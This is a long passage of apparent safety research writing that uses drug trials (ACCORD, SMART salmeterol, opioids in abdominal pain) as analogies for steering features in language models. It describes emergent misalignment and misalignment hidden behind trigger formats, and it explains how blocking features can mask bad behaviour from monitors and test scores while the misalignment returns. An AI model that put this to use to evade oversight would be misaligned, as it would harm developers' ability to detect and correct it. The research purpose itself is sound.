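Teplizumab, an antibody the FDA approved in 2022, acts closer to the cause by dampening the immune attack. Doctors give it to people who show signs of that attack but do not yet have symptoms. In the main trial it delayed the disease by about two years. Each year without insulin treatment spares a patient much work and risk, but most people who take the drug can still expect to need insulin eventually.

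A steered AI model is like a patient on insulin. The training that taught the model its bad behavior is over, just as the immune attack that caused the diabetes may be, and steering can offset the result for as long as it stays on. The developer then has to make sure that every copy of the model runs with the steering, including copies that customers adapt or run themselves, because leaving it out would be like missing a dose of insulin.

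### The ACCORD trial

Type 2 diabetes is a different disease, in which the body responds poorly to insulin and the pancreas cannot make enough extra to compensate. Patients are usually older and often also have high blood pressure or heart disease. In earlier studies, each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with a 12 to 14% higher risk of death after adjustment for other risk factors.

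The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c to normal would prevent heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. The trial, reported in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008), enrolled 10,251 patients in the United States and Canada with an average age of 62. About a third had already had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, and the others were at high risk of one. The investigators randomly assigned patients to an HbA1c target of either below 6.0% or 7.0 to 7.9%. Doctors could use any combination of approved drugs to reach the target.

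HbA1c fell from 8.1% to 6.4% in the intensive group and to 7.5% in the standard group. If the earlier association had been entirely causal, a gap of 1.1 points should have reduced deaths by roughly 12 or 13%. Instead, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). That is one extra death for every 95 patients treated for three and a half years. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment 17 months early.

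The other results were mixed. Fewer patients in the intensive group had a nonfatal heart attack (3.6% against 4.6%), but more died of heart disease or stroke (2.6% against 1.8%). The trial's main outcome combined these events with nonfatal strokes and showed no significant difference, so a reader who saw only that figure would have missed the extra deaths.

### Why more patients died

Hypoglycemia is the most obvious possible cause of the deaths. Each year, 3.1% of the intensive group had an episode that needed medical help, compared with 1.0% of the standard group, and low glucose can trigger dangerous heart rhythms. But the committee that reviewed the deaths judged that only one in each group was probably related to hypoglycemia. It could have missed some, since low glucose is hard to detect after someone dies alone at night. *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*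 also raises the possibility that severe episodes are mostly a sign of frailty in patients who were already more likely to die.

The speed of treatment may also have mattered. In the first four months, HbA1c fell by 1.4 points in the intensive group and 0.6 in the standard group. Patients in the intensive group also took more drugs, in more combinations, and gained an average of 3.5 kilograms in three years. Gerstein and colleagues examined the effects of particular drugs, weight gain and hypoglycemia, and found no clear explanation.

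Low glucose itself seems less likely to be the cause. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a later analysis found extra deaths only among intensively treated patients whose average HbA1c during treatment was above 7%, meaning their glucose had not come down as planned. Perhaps their doctors kept adding drugs to little effect. However, as in CAST, patients who respond well to treatment may simply be healthier.

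Other trials of the same strategy did not find a clear rise in deaths. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with two of them, and the hypoglycemia figures here come from *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*:

| Trial | Patients | HbA1c at the start | HbA1c reached, intensive and standard | Change in deaths | Severe hypoglycemia, intensive and standard |
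|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 8.1% | 6.4% and 7.5% | 22% more | 10.5% and 3.5% |
| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 7.2% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 7% fewer (not significant) | 2.7% and 1.5% |
| VADT | 1,791 | 9.5% | 6.9% and 8.4% | 6.5% more (not significant) | 21.2% and 9.9% |

ADVANCE is the most informative comparison with ACCORD. Its patients reached the same HbA1c of 6.4% without any excess of deaths, but they started closer to that level and had far less hypoglycemia. VADT had even more hypoglycemia than ACCORD, although the trials defined severe episodes differently. VADT was also too small to rule out a rise in deaths as large as ACCORD's.

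The UK Prospective Diabetes Study enrolled people who had just developed type 2 diabetes. *Clinical implications of cardiovascular outcome trials in type 2 diabetes* reports that after ten years, intensive treatment had reduced damage to small blood vessels but not heart attacks or strokes. Over the next ten years, the intensively treated patients had 15% fewer heart attacks and 13% fewer deaths, even though the groups' glucose levels soon converged. Lowering glucose may therefore protect the heart if it starts early and has many years to work.

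Chance could also account for some of the ACCORD result, because the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* reports that intensive treatment was protective in ACCORD after adjustment for patients who switched treatments. That adjustment relies on assumptions about why patients switched, so it is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison. Most likely, fast, heavy treatment was dangerous for older patients who already had diseased arteries, but nobody has established how it killed them.

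### Overshooting the target

Lowering a harmful marker usually brings smaller gains as it approaches normal, while the effort needed to lower it further increases. This example uses invented numbers for serious events per 100 patients:

| HbA1c | Events from high glucose | Events from treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 8% | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 7% | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 6% | 3 | 7 | 10 |

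Each step down prevents some events from high glucose, so the marker is on the causal path at every level. But the last step prevents two events and causes four. A trial comparing 9% with 7% would show a large benefit, and one comparing 7% with 6% would show harm. The best target also depends on the patient. Someone with fragile arteries might have more events from treatment in every row, which would raise the best target.

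A healthy person can have an HbA1c of 5% without this danger, because the pancreas stops releasing insulin as glucose falls. A patient who reaches the same figure with several drugs lacks that protection, so the normal range for healthy people is not necessarily the right target for treatment.

The same problem arises when a developer decides how strongly to steer. Suppose that a feature's activity is *f*, and that its usual activity in harmless conversations is *f*₀. Subtracting a fixed amount of the feature's direction *d* resembles the fixed hourly dose in the 1967 cholera trial. It is too little when the feature is very active, and it pushes the model below its usual range when the feature is quiet. The developer could instead remove only the excess:

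h ← h − max(0, f − f₀) d

This doesn't change the model when the feature is at or below its usual level. It might not improve behavior, since the excess might not be what causes the harm, but it avoids pushing the feature below a level the developer has some reason to think is safe.

### When replacing what is missing is enough

Rehydration works for cholera because fluid loss causes the deaths and the infection ends by itself. Insulin works for diabetes, even though the cause never goes away, because patients can replace the missing hormone for the rest of their lives. In both diseases, the effect that doctors treat causes most of the harm, which nobody had shown for the extra heartbeats in CAST.

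High glucose meets that condition only partly in type 2 diabetes. It damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, so lowering it helps protect them. But heart disease in these patients also comes from high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats and other problems that insulin does not correct. HbA1c can therefore be a good surrogate for eye damage but a poor one for death, even in the same patient taking the same drug.

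## Asthma relievers and painkillers, and whether relief hides disease

Some treatments can mask a disease by removing the sign that would have warned of trouble. Insulin doesn't do this, because patients who take it can still measure their glucose. Doctors have worried that reliever inhalers mask asthma, because they ease breathing without treating the underlying inflammation, and that painkillers might hide the signs that a patient with severe abdominal pain needs surgery. The worry was largely justified for asthma, but trials have found little support for it in abdominal pain.

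### How an inhaler can hide worsening asthma

In an asthma attack, the muscle around the airways tightens and the patient struggles to breathe. The muscle overreacts because the airways are inflamed, and the inflammation also makes their lining swell. Short-acting beta-agonists such as albuterol and terbutaline relax the muscle within minutes but don't treat the inflammation. Inhaled steroids do reduce it, though patients feel no immediate relief.

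Salmeterol, introduced in the 1990s, is a long-acting beta-agonist that patients take twice a day to prevent symptoms. *Potential Masking Effects of Salmeterol on Airway Inflammation in Asthma* (1998) describes a direct test of whether it hides inflammation. The 13 patients all needed high doses of inhaled steroids. The researchers lowered each patient's dose every week until the patient's asthma flared up or they were off steroids. Every patient went through this twice, once on salmeterol and once on placebo.

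Patients on salmeterol managed with less steroid, cutting their average dose by 87%, compared with 69% on placebo. But the researchers also measured eosinophils, white blood cells that gather in inflamed airways, in the mucus patients coughed up. In the week before a flare-up, the eosinophil level averaged 19.9% on salmeterol and 9.3% on placebo. Symptoms and lung function had stayed stable while eosinophils rose, so patients on salmeterol had more inflammation than those on placebo before they had any warning.

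A larger trial found the same pattern in milder asthma. In *Long-acting β2-agonist monotherapy vs continued therapy with inhaled corticosteroids*, Lazarus, Boushey and colleagues studied 164 patients whose asthma was well controlled on a low-dose steroid. For 16 weeks, 54 stayed on the steroid, 54 switched to salmeterol and the rest to placebo. The salmeterol and steroid groups had similar symptoms, lung function and quality of life. But treatment failed in 24% of the salmeterol group and 6% of the steroid group, and eosinophils rose only in the salmeterol group.

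### The SMART trial

*The Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial* (SMART; Nelson, Weiss and colleagues, 2006) tested whether salmeterol increased deaths and life-threatening asthma attacks. The investigators randomly assigned 26,355 people to add either salmeterol or a placebo to their usual treatment for 28 weeks. Patients saw a study doctor once, went home with all their study inhalers, and had a phone call every four weeks.

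Thirteen people died of asthma on salmeterol and three on placebo, a relative risk of 4.37 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 15.34). That is about one extra death for every 1,300 people who took the drug. The trial's main outcome, which combined deaths from any respiratory cause with life-threatening episodes, did not differ significantly between the groups (50 on salmeterol, 36 on placebo). The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, stopped the trial at less than half its planned size because it had trouble finding patients and saw early signs of harm in African Americans.

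Patients on salmeterol were nevertheless less likely to leave the trial because their asthma was getting worse. An earlier British trial also found that fewer patients withdrew with worsening asthma on salmeterol than on albuterol, but that more died of asthma, although the difference in deaths could have been due to chance. Someone who judged the drug only by these withdrawals would have concluded that it was helping.

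### Whether steroids protected patients

Just under half the SMART patients were using inhaled steroids when they joined. Nelson and colleagues later split the deaths by this initial use:

| Deaths | Salmeterol | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, patients using steroids | 4 of 6,127 | 3 of 6,138 |
| Asthma, patients not using steroids | 9 of 7,049 | 0 of 7,041 |
| Any respiratory cause, patients using steroids | 10 of 6,127 | 5 of 6,138 |
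| Any respiratory cause, patients not using steroids | 14 of 7,049 | 6 of 7,041 |

The asthma deaths suggest that salmeterol was dangerous only without a steroid. But there were only 16 of them, seven among steroid users. If steroids made no difference to the drug's effect, all three placebo deaths would still fall among those seven about 6% of the time:

(7 × 6 × 5) / (16 × 15 × 14) = 0.06

Respiratory deaths overall also roughly doubled on salmeterol, whether or not patients used steroids. Nelson and colleagues thought they could not draw a conclusion from the comparison, partly because they had not planned it in advance.

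*New approach to intermittent and mild asthma therapy*, a review of asthma guidance, reports that experts blamed inadequate treatment of inflammation for the deaths of 13 people taking salmeterol, since nine of them had not been using a steroid. But just as many patients on placebo were not using steroids, and none of them died of asthma. Unless the difference was due to chance, salmeterol must somehow have made untreated inflammation more dangerous.

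### Direct harm or delayed treatment

The drug may have done harm directly. According to the review *Beta-Adrenergic Agonists*, regular use can make the airways respond less to these drugs, so a patient's rescue inhaler may work less well in a severe attack. Taking a steroid as well may not fully prevent this.

The other explanation is masking, in which a patient who feels well may stop taking steroids or wait too long to get help while the inflammation worsens. The trials that measured eosinophils show that salmeterol can hide inflammation. They don't show that masking caused deaths in SMART, which was not designed to find out whether patients had delayed seeking care.

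The differences between African American and white patients fit fairly well with the idea that symptom relief masked worsening disease. Among African Americans, 19 people on salmeterol and four on placebo died of asthma or had a life-threatening attack, compared with 17 and 16 among white patients. African American patients had more severe asthma when they joined the trial and were less likely to use steroids (38% against 49%), so masking would have been more dangerous for them. Nelson and colleagues also considered whether genetic differences in how people respond to the drug played a role, but could not test this.

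The two explanations make different predictions about patients who reliably take a steroid with the drug. If masking was the main problem, the extra risk should mostly disappear, because the steroid treats the inflammation they can't feel. If patients had become less responsive to rescue inhalers, some extra risk should remain even with the steroid.

The FDA ordered the manufacturers to run large trials comparing the combination with a steroid alone. *Combined Analysis of Asthma Safety Trials of Long-Acting β2-Agonists* (Busse, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) pooled the results for 36,010 patients over about six months. In the combination group, 0.66% had a serious asthma event, meaning a hospital stay, a breathing tube or death, compared with 0.60% on the steroid alone (relative risk 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.43). Black patients had no clear increase in risk either. Fewer patients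 had flare-ups on the combination (9.8%) than on the steroid alone (11.7%).

These results support the masking explanation, but they don't rule out direct harm. Nearly all the serious events were hospital stays. Two patients died of asthma, both on the combination, too few to show whether the risk of death differed. The death rates in SMART would have produced about 18 asthma deaths on the combination and four on the steroid alone, so these patients were probably at lower risk to begin with. The trials excluded anyone who had already had a life-threatening attack. Besides treating the inflammation, a steroid might offset a direct harm of the drug.

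Doctors could act without settling the question, because when both drugs are in one inhaler, patients can't take the one that relieves symptoms without the one that treats the disease. In December 2017, the FDA (2017) removed its most prominent warning about asthma deaths from the combination inhalers but kept it on long-acting beta-agonists sold alone.

### Relief that also treats the cause

Short-acting relievers remained the standard treatment for mild asthma long after SMART. According to the review of asthma guidance, this was due to a belief that mild asthma was mainly a problem of tight muscle, although a 1988 study had found inflammation even in people with mild asthma and no symptoms.

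Formoterol offered an alternative. It is long-acting like salmeterol but also works quickly, so patients can use it as a reliever. Manufacturers can also combine it with the steroid budesonide in one inhaler. *Inhaled Combined Budesonide–Formoterol as Needed in Mild Asthma* reports the SYGMA 1 trial, in which each puff contained 200 micrograms of budesonide. Someone who took three puffs on a bad day would get 600 micrograms of steroid. The steroid dose rises when symptoms do, without the patient having to decide to treat the inflammation.

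The investigators compared this combination inhaler with terbutaline for a year, with both used only when needed. According to The Hospitalist's *'Two out of three ain't bad'*, patients had well-controlled asthma in 34.4% of weeks on the combination and 31.1% on terbutaline, but had 64% fewer flare-ups on the combination. Weekly control was therefore a poor guide to how much better the combination prevented flare-ups.

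*Controlled Trial of Budesonide-Formoterol as Needed for Mild Asthma* (Beasley, Holliday and colleagues) reports a similar trial, Novel START, in which there were nine severe flare-ups on the combination and 23 on albuterol. Patients knew which drug they were taking, and AstraZeneca, which sells such an inhaler, helped fund the trial. SYGMA 1 was blinded, so patients' expectations are unlikely to explain the benefit there. Neither trial shows that relievers do harm, because the steroid alone could account for the difference.

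In 2019, the Global Initiative for Asthma (GINA), which publishes international treatment guidance, began recommending against treating asthma with a short-acting beta-agonist alone, preferring a steroid with a fast-acting reliever (*As-needed inhaled corticosteroids in asthma*, 2026). The 2026 edition of its guidance also drops reliever-only treatment for children aged 6 to 11 (O'Rourke, *GINA axes SABA-only for children in 2026 update*, 2026). GINA now recommends inhaled steroids for everyone with asthma from the age of six (*World Asthma Day*, 2026). For adults and adolescents, the preferred treatment is a single steroid-formoterol inhaler, which patients use either as needed or both daily and as needed, according to Practice Nurse.

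### Painkillers before a diagnosis

Severe abdominal pain can come from appendicitis, a blocked bowel, gallstones or nothing serious. Doctors press on the abdomen to find where it is tender and whether the muscles are rigid, since these signs may mean the patient needs surgery. In 1921 the British surgeon Zachary Cope warned that morphine could hide these signs and delay an operation. For decades afterward, many surgeons withheld painkillers until they had made a diagnosis.

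The warning was more reasonable in 1921. TheNNT's *Opiates Given During the Evaluation of Abdominal Pain* notes that doctors then often gave morphine in doses of 30 or 60 mg, which may well have been enough to make an examination useless. Most later trials used 5 to 15 mg. Doctors in 1921 also had no antibiotics, CT scans or drugs to reverse an opioid.

The habit outlasted these conditions. In a survey of American emergency physicians that AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* summarizes, 85% of the 443 respondents thought that careful use of opioids did not hide important signs, but just as many still waited until a surgeon had examined the patient before giving opioids.

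In *Randomized Clinical Trial of Morphine in Acute Abdominal Pain*, Gallagher, Esses and colleagues tested whether pain relief hides disease. They gave 160 patients either morphine or a placebo. Fifteen minutes later, a doctor who had not seen the patient before took a history, examined the abdomen and chose the most likely diagnosis without any scans or laboratory tests. The investigators then followed the patients for at least six weeks to find out what had been wrong.

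Pain fell by 33 points on a 100-point scale with morphine and by 2 with placebo. In each group, the doctors made 11 errors that could have harmed the patient, so 86% of diagnoses were adequate after morphine and 85% after placebo. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 11 percentage points worse with morphine to 12 percentage points better.

Payne and Neupane (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Opioid Analgesia in Acute Abdominal Presentations*, reviewed this and other randomized trials. Five of them reported the share of correct diagnoses:

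| Year | Patients | Opioid | Correct on opioid | Correct on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 71 | Morphine | 80% | 61% |
| 2003 | 74 | Morphine | 64% | 67% |
| 2006 (Gallagher and colleagues) | 153 | Morphine | 86% | 85% |
| 2012 | 80, aged 65 or over | Morphine | 80% | 78% |
| 2012 | 210, in three groups | Tramadol | 96% | 94% |

The trials defined a correct diagnosis differently, so the useful comparison is within each row. None shows a clear loss of accuracy.

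Cochrane's *The use of analgesia for acute abdominal pain (AAP) does not mask clinical findings* reached a similar conclusion from eight trials. TheNNT's *Opiate Analgesia for Acute Abdominal Pain* reports a pooled relative risk of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.29) for a wrong diagnosis on opioids, based on six trials with 786 patients. For errors in treatment decisions, the relative risk was 0.77 (0.23 to 2.54) in three trials with 488 patients. Four of the eight trials had a high risk of bias.

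Opioids could therefore still cause up to 29% more wrong diagnoses, or more than double the treatment errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 14% to 17% would take about 2,300 patients in each group, or 4,600 in total. The six trials together had about a sixth of that total.

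### Why relief did little harm to diagnosis

Cochrane's title overstates the case, because painkillers sometimes change what a doctor finds. In the trial of older patients, rigidity changed more often after morphine. *Tips from Other Journals*, by Wellbery, summarizes another review, which concluded that opioids appear to alter the examination without making treatment decisions worse. However, that review's figures could not rule out a 3.6-point rise in errors.

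Moderate doses reduce pain without eliminating it, so doctors can still examine the patient. Gallagher and colleagues' result is good evidence that the examination remains useful, because their doctors used only the examination and the patient's history. Relief may help, since a patient in less pain can relax and let a doctor press more deeply. In a 2013 trial, doctors changed their diagnosis for 10 of 46 patients after tramadol and 2 of 49 after placebo. Eight of the ten changes after tramadol were toward the correct diagnosis.

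Painkillers also leave some evidence unchanged. Blood tests can still show signs of infection, and scans can still show an inflamed appendix. In Gallagher and colleagues' trial, 80% of patients eventually had a CT scan. These tests provide a second chance to catch an error, but they can't explain why the doctors did equally well without them.

Some scans do depend on pain. One sign of an inflamed gallbladder is pain when the operator presses the ultrasound probe against it. In a trial of 30 patients, this sign was unclear in nine of the radiology scans, and the radiologists blamed the pain medication for three of these. The ultrasound could still show gallstones, but the part that relied on pain was no longer dependable.

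### When another sign is still visible

Unlike the emergency patient, who has a doctor nearby looking for the cause, a SMART patient was at home for 28 weeks, and breathlessness was the main warning that the disease was getting worse. Measuring lung function would not necessarily have helped, because salmeterol improves that too. In the masking study, the eosinophil count provided a warning because it measured inflammation rather than airway muscle tightness.

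An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that one sign catches a serious problem with probability *p* and another independently catches it with probability *q*. The chance that both miss it is:

(1 − p)(1 − q)

If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, doctors miss 2% of cases. If a treatment hides the first sign completely but leaves the second alone, they miss 10%. If it weakens both, so that each catches only 20% of cases, they miss 64%. Hiding the first sign therefore leads to more missed cases even when the second is good, and the second is much less useful if the treatment affects it too.

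Suppressing one sign of a disease is therefore safer when someone still monitors another sign that the treatment doesn't affect. It is also safer when the patient also gets treatment for the cause, as with a steroid-formoterol inhaler, because there is then less disease to miss.

### What would reveal the problem in a model

A developer who suppresses a feature should ask what else would reveal the problem. Suppose a feature is active when a model deceives users, and a monitor flags conversations in which it is active. Steering against the feature will also make the monitor flag fewer conversations, even if the model still deceives users in some other way. The developer could instead check the model's statements against records of what it did, or investigate users' complaints. A monitor that reads a closely related feature may be no more reliable, just as a lung-function test can look good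 in a patient taking salmeterol while airway inflammation worsens. Good test scores are also weak evidence if they depend on the model recognizing the test.

The masking study suggests an experiment in which developers train several copies of a model on increasing amounts of bad data, then run each copy with and without the suppression. If the remaining checks detect the bad behavior only in copies trained on more bad data when the suppression is on, the suppression is masking the problem. The difference between the smallest amounts of bad data at which the checks detect the behavior with and without the suppression would show by how much.

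Developers could also send a sample of real requests to an unsteered copy of the model whose answers never reach users. If the copy behaves worse from one version to the next while the steered model still looks fine, the underlying problem is growing.

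## Blocking the features behind emergent misalignment

The method in *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) is the closest AI counterpart to a drug that corrects a marker. It suppresses a small set of internal features while a model trains on bad examples. After one pass through the examples, it had prevented most of the broad misbehavior that such training normally causes. With longer training, the misbehavior returned even though the features remained suppressed.

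### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This spread from a narrow set of bad examples to bad behavior in general is called emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the requests explained that the insecure code was for teaching. The answers were just as insecure, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

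*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The researchers tested the models on 44 questions that might draw out bad behavior, such as how to make a quick buck. An ordinary answer suggested mowing lawns, and a misaligned one suggested selling counterfeit goods. An AI grader judged roughly 60% of answers misaligned for models trained on bad advice, about 20% for those trained on insecure code, and 0% for the original GPT-4o.

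These scores are still only markers, because nobody in these studies measured how the models behaved with real users.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know what the bad training had changed inside the model. They ran the 44 questions through GPT-4o before and after the training and measured its internal activity using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They then ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen and kept the top 1,000.

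A rise in activity is only a correlation, so the researchers tested each of the 1,000 features by steering. They looked for features that, when strengthened, made the original model misbehave while no more than 10% of its answers were incoherent. Suppressing the ten strongest could also reduce misbehavior in the badly trained models.

The most powerful of the ten was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o raised the misalignment score from zero to 57%, about as high as training on bad advice did.

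Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from the text it first trains on. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so training on bad advice strengthens the features for such characters. Those features also affect how the model answers questions on other subjects.

The toxic persona feature is on a causal path to misalignment but accounts for only part of it. On a separate set of factual questions, models trained on bad advice scored between 61% and 92% for wrong answers. Strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original model produced no wrong answers, but strengthening a sarcasm feature produced some. Other features therefore seem to account for part of what the models learned from the bad advice.

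The feature was also a useful early warning. Its activity rose clearly when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score did not rise until 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

### Repair with good examples

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a misaligned model with more training. They took a GPT-4o model that scored 17.7% after training on insecure code, then trained it on secure code. About 120 examples brought the score down to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice brought it down to 0.5%, so the good examples did not have to be about code.

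The repair was less complete on other tests. Some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to normal after five times as much retraining. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure code in its training data, only 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, but that was about ten times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Training on the helpful conversations had removed most of the misalignment and hidden some of the rest from the usual test.

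Retraining is still closer than steering to treating the cause, because it changes what the model has learned. When a few hundred good examples work this well, a developer would need a reason to suppress a feature instead.

### Helpful features that bad training weakens

The first OpenAI study focused on features that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. Many related to answering questions and giving sensible advice. The feature whose activity fell furthest is normally most active as the assistant begins its reply, and the texts most typical of it resemble ChatGPT's usual explanations.

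Strengthening this one feature brought misalignment below 1% in every badly trained model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Strengthening the other features that reduced misalignment also made the models less coherent.

Many of the features that best repaired a misaligned model did little to misalign a healthy one when suppressed. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona feature drives misalignment, while the helpful features protect against it. Restoring a protective feature is more like giving insulin to someone who lacks it than like suppressing extra heartbeats. A developer who looks only for overactive features could therefore miss the best one to treat.

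### How BLOCK-EM chooses features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to stop a model from learning the broad bad behavior, rather than repair it afterward. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 32 layers, and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, applied to the output of layer 20.

They first made a misaligned copy by training the model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. They then chose features in three stages:

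1. For each feature, they measured the change in its average activity between the original model and the misaligned copy. They kept the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. They steered with each of these 500 features at a fixed strength. In the original model they pushed the feature in the direction it had moved during the bad training, to see if this induced misalignment. In the misaligned copy they pushed it back, to see if this repaired the model. They kept about 80.
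3. They varied the steering strength for each remaining feature and recorded its strongest effect with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the best 20.

The score for a feature *k* in the last stage was the sum of its two effects:

score(k) = (rise in misalignment in the original model) + (fall in misalignment in the misaligned copy)

A feature that raised misalignment from 0 to 15% in one model and lowered it from 40% to 30% in the other would score 25 points. For their main results, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a variant of this score that required features to have some effect in both models, then ranked them only by how much they lowered misalignment in the second.

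Using steering tests to choose which features to block made a large difference. When the researchers blocked 20 random features instead, misalignment did not fall. Blocking the 20 features whose activity had changed most reduced it only partly. Many features evidently change during bad training without doing much to cause the bad behavior, just as some markers correlate with a disease but do not help cause its outcome.

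### The penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then started again from the original model and repeated the bad training with a penalty on the chosen features. Let *z* be a feature's activity in the model as it trains and *z*₀ its activity in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. *K*⁺ is the set of chosen features that rise with misalignment, and *K*⁻ is the set that fall. For each piece of text, the penalty is:

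L_block = Σ over K⁺ of max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(0, z₀ − z)²

Training then minimizes the average of:

L_total = L_task + λ L_block

L_task measures how badly the model reproduces the training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a feature in *K*⁺ has an activity of 2 in the original model. Raising its activity to 5 during training adds 9 to the penalty, while lowering it to 1 adds nothing. The penalty is one-sided, so training can still change the model in any way that does not move these 20 features in the bad direction.

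Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the bad examples in the training data because they wanted the model to learn to give bad financial advice and still behave well on everything else. This is a harder test than most developers would face, since they would not usually want to keep the narrow bad behavior.

### Results after one pass through the data

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of 29 test questions were misaligned. A penalty of λ = 1,000 cut this to 21% and produced almost no incoherent answers. At λ = 100,000, the misaligned share fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent, off-topic or absurd.

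An incoherent answer cannot also count as misaligned, so up to 12 of the 37 points of improvement at the strongest setting could reflect worse answers. In another version, the researchers trained only the layers up to layer 20. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence, which suggests that most of the improvement was real.

Another experiment penalized the 20 features from the finance experiment during training on six sets of bad examples from different domains. At λ = 13,000, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models were about 4% worse at the narrow bad task they were supposed to learn. Features found in one domain therefore worked in others, which makes them more useful, just as a marker is more useful if it holds for several causes of a disease. The whole procedure also worked on two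 other small models.

These results show that the 20 features accounted for most of the broad misalignment that developed during a short period of training. But the test questions were general, so the results do not rule out triggers like the Python instruction that Dubiński and colleagues used.

### How misalignment returned

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then trained for more epochs (passes through the same examples) with the penalty still on. Misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. After two epochs at λ = 3,000, one model gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time.

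The penalty stayed close to zero throughout. The blocked features had not become active again, so a developer monitoring only those features would have seen no sign that nearly a third of the test answers were misaligned. In Wang and colleagues' study, a rise in the toxic persona feature gave early warning of misalignment. Penalizing features like it during training removes this warning.

This could have happened in at least three ways. The features may have changed their meaning during the longer training, so that the penalty no longer acted on the right thing. The model may have come to represent the same bad character through other features at layer 20 or earlier. Or the later layers, which the penalty did not reach, may have learned to produce bad behavior from a harmless signal at layer 20.

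The researchers tested the last explanation by freezing layers 21 to 32 during the longer training. Misalignment still returned, so it did not require changes in these later layers.

They also used activation patching, which replaces part of one model's internal activity with the corresponding activity from another. As the misaligned model wrote each word, they replaced its activations at layer 20 with those of the original model reading the same text. Misalignment fell to zero and no answers were incoherent, even though the later layers kept the misaligned model's weights. In a second test, they patched only the activations for the question. Patching the layers before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching the later ones.

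The information behind the bad behavior must therefore have been present by layer 20. But the patching replaced all the activity at that layer, not just a few features, so it cannot show which features carried the information. The patching would have worked equally well if the old features had changed their meaning.

The evidence that the features kept their meaning is weaker. The sparse autoencoder could still reconstruct the activity at layer 20 accurately after the longer training. That makes a large change in the model's representations less likely, but a feature's meaning could change without making the reconstruction worse.

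The best evidence for other features came from repeating the search on the model in which misalignment had returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found 20 features at layer 20 that could still steer misalignment, with an average score of 14 points compared with 24 for the original set. When they blocked 100 features drawn from both searches, misalignment stayed lower throughout the longer training. Larger sets tend to suppress misalignment better anyway, so some of this improvement may have come from blocking more features rather than from including the new ones. A comparison with 100 features from the original search alone would have been more informative.

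Rerouting through other features is the most likely explanation. It fits Fleming and DeMets's case of a disease that causes the outcome through several paths when the treatment blocks only one. But a disease usually has its second path before treatment begins, while the longer training may have created or strengthened the model's second path after the first was blocked, much as bacteria become resistant during a course of antibiotics.

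### Why a block can work briefly and then fail

A small invented model shows how the same penalty can succeed at first and fail later. Suppose that playing a bad character helps a model reproduce bad advice, so training pushes the strength of that character, *B*, toward 10. Two features contribute to it:

B = u + 0.1v

Each training step changes a feature in proportion to its influence on *B* and to the remaining gap:

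change in u = 0.1 × (10 − B)  
change in v = 0.01 × (10 − B)

Both features start at zero. Without a penalty, *u* does nearly all the work. If a penalty holds *u* at zero, only *v* can grow, and *B* rises about a hundred times more slowly:

| Training steps | B without the penalty | B with u blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.95 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

A researcher who stopped after 50 steps would report a 95% reduction. After 3,000 steps, almost none of that reduction would remain, and *u* would still be zero.

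Now suppose the developer trains without a penalty, stops, and then suppresses *u* while the model runs. By the end of training, *u* is about 9.9 and *v* is about 1. Removing *u* leaves *B* at 0.1, and *B* stays there because no further training increases *v*. In this example, suppression fails during long training but works well on the finished model. Real models have far more than two features, and several of them may already be strong when training ends.

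### Inducing misbehavior and suppressing it

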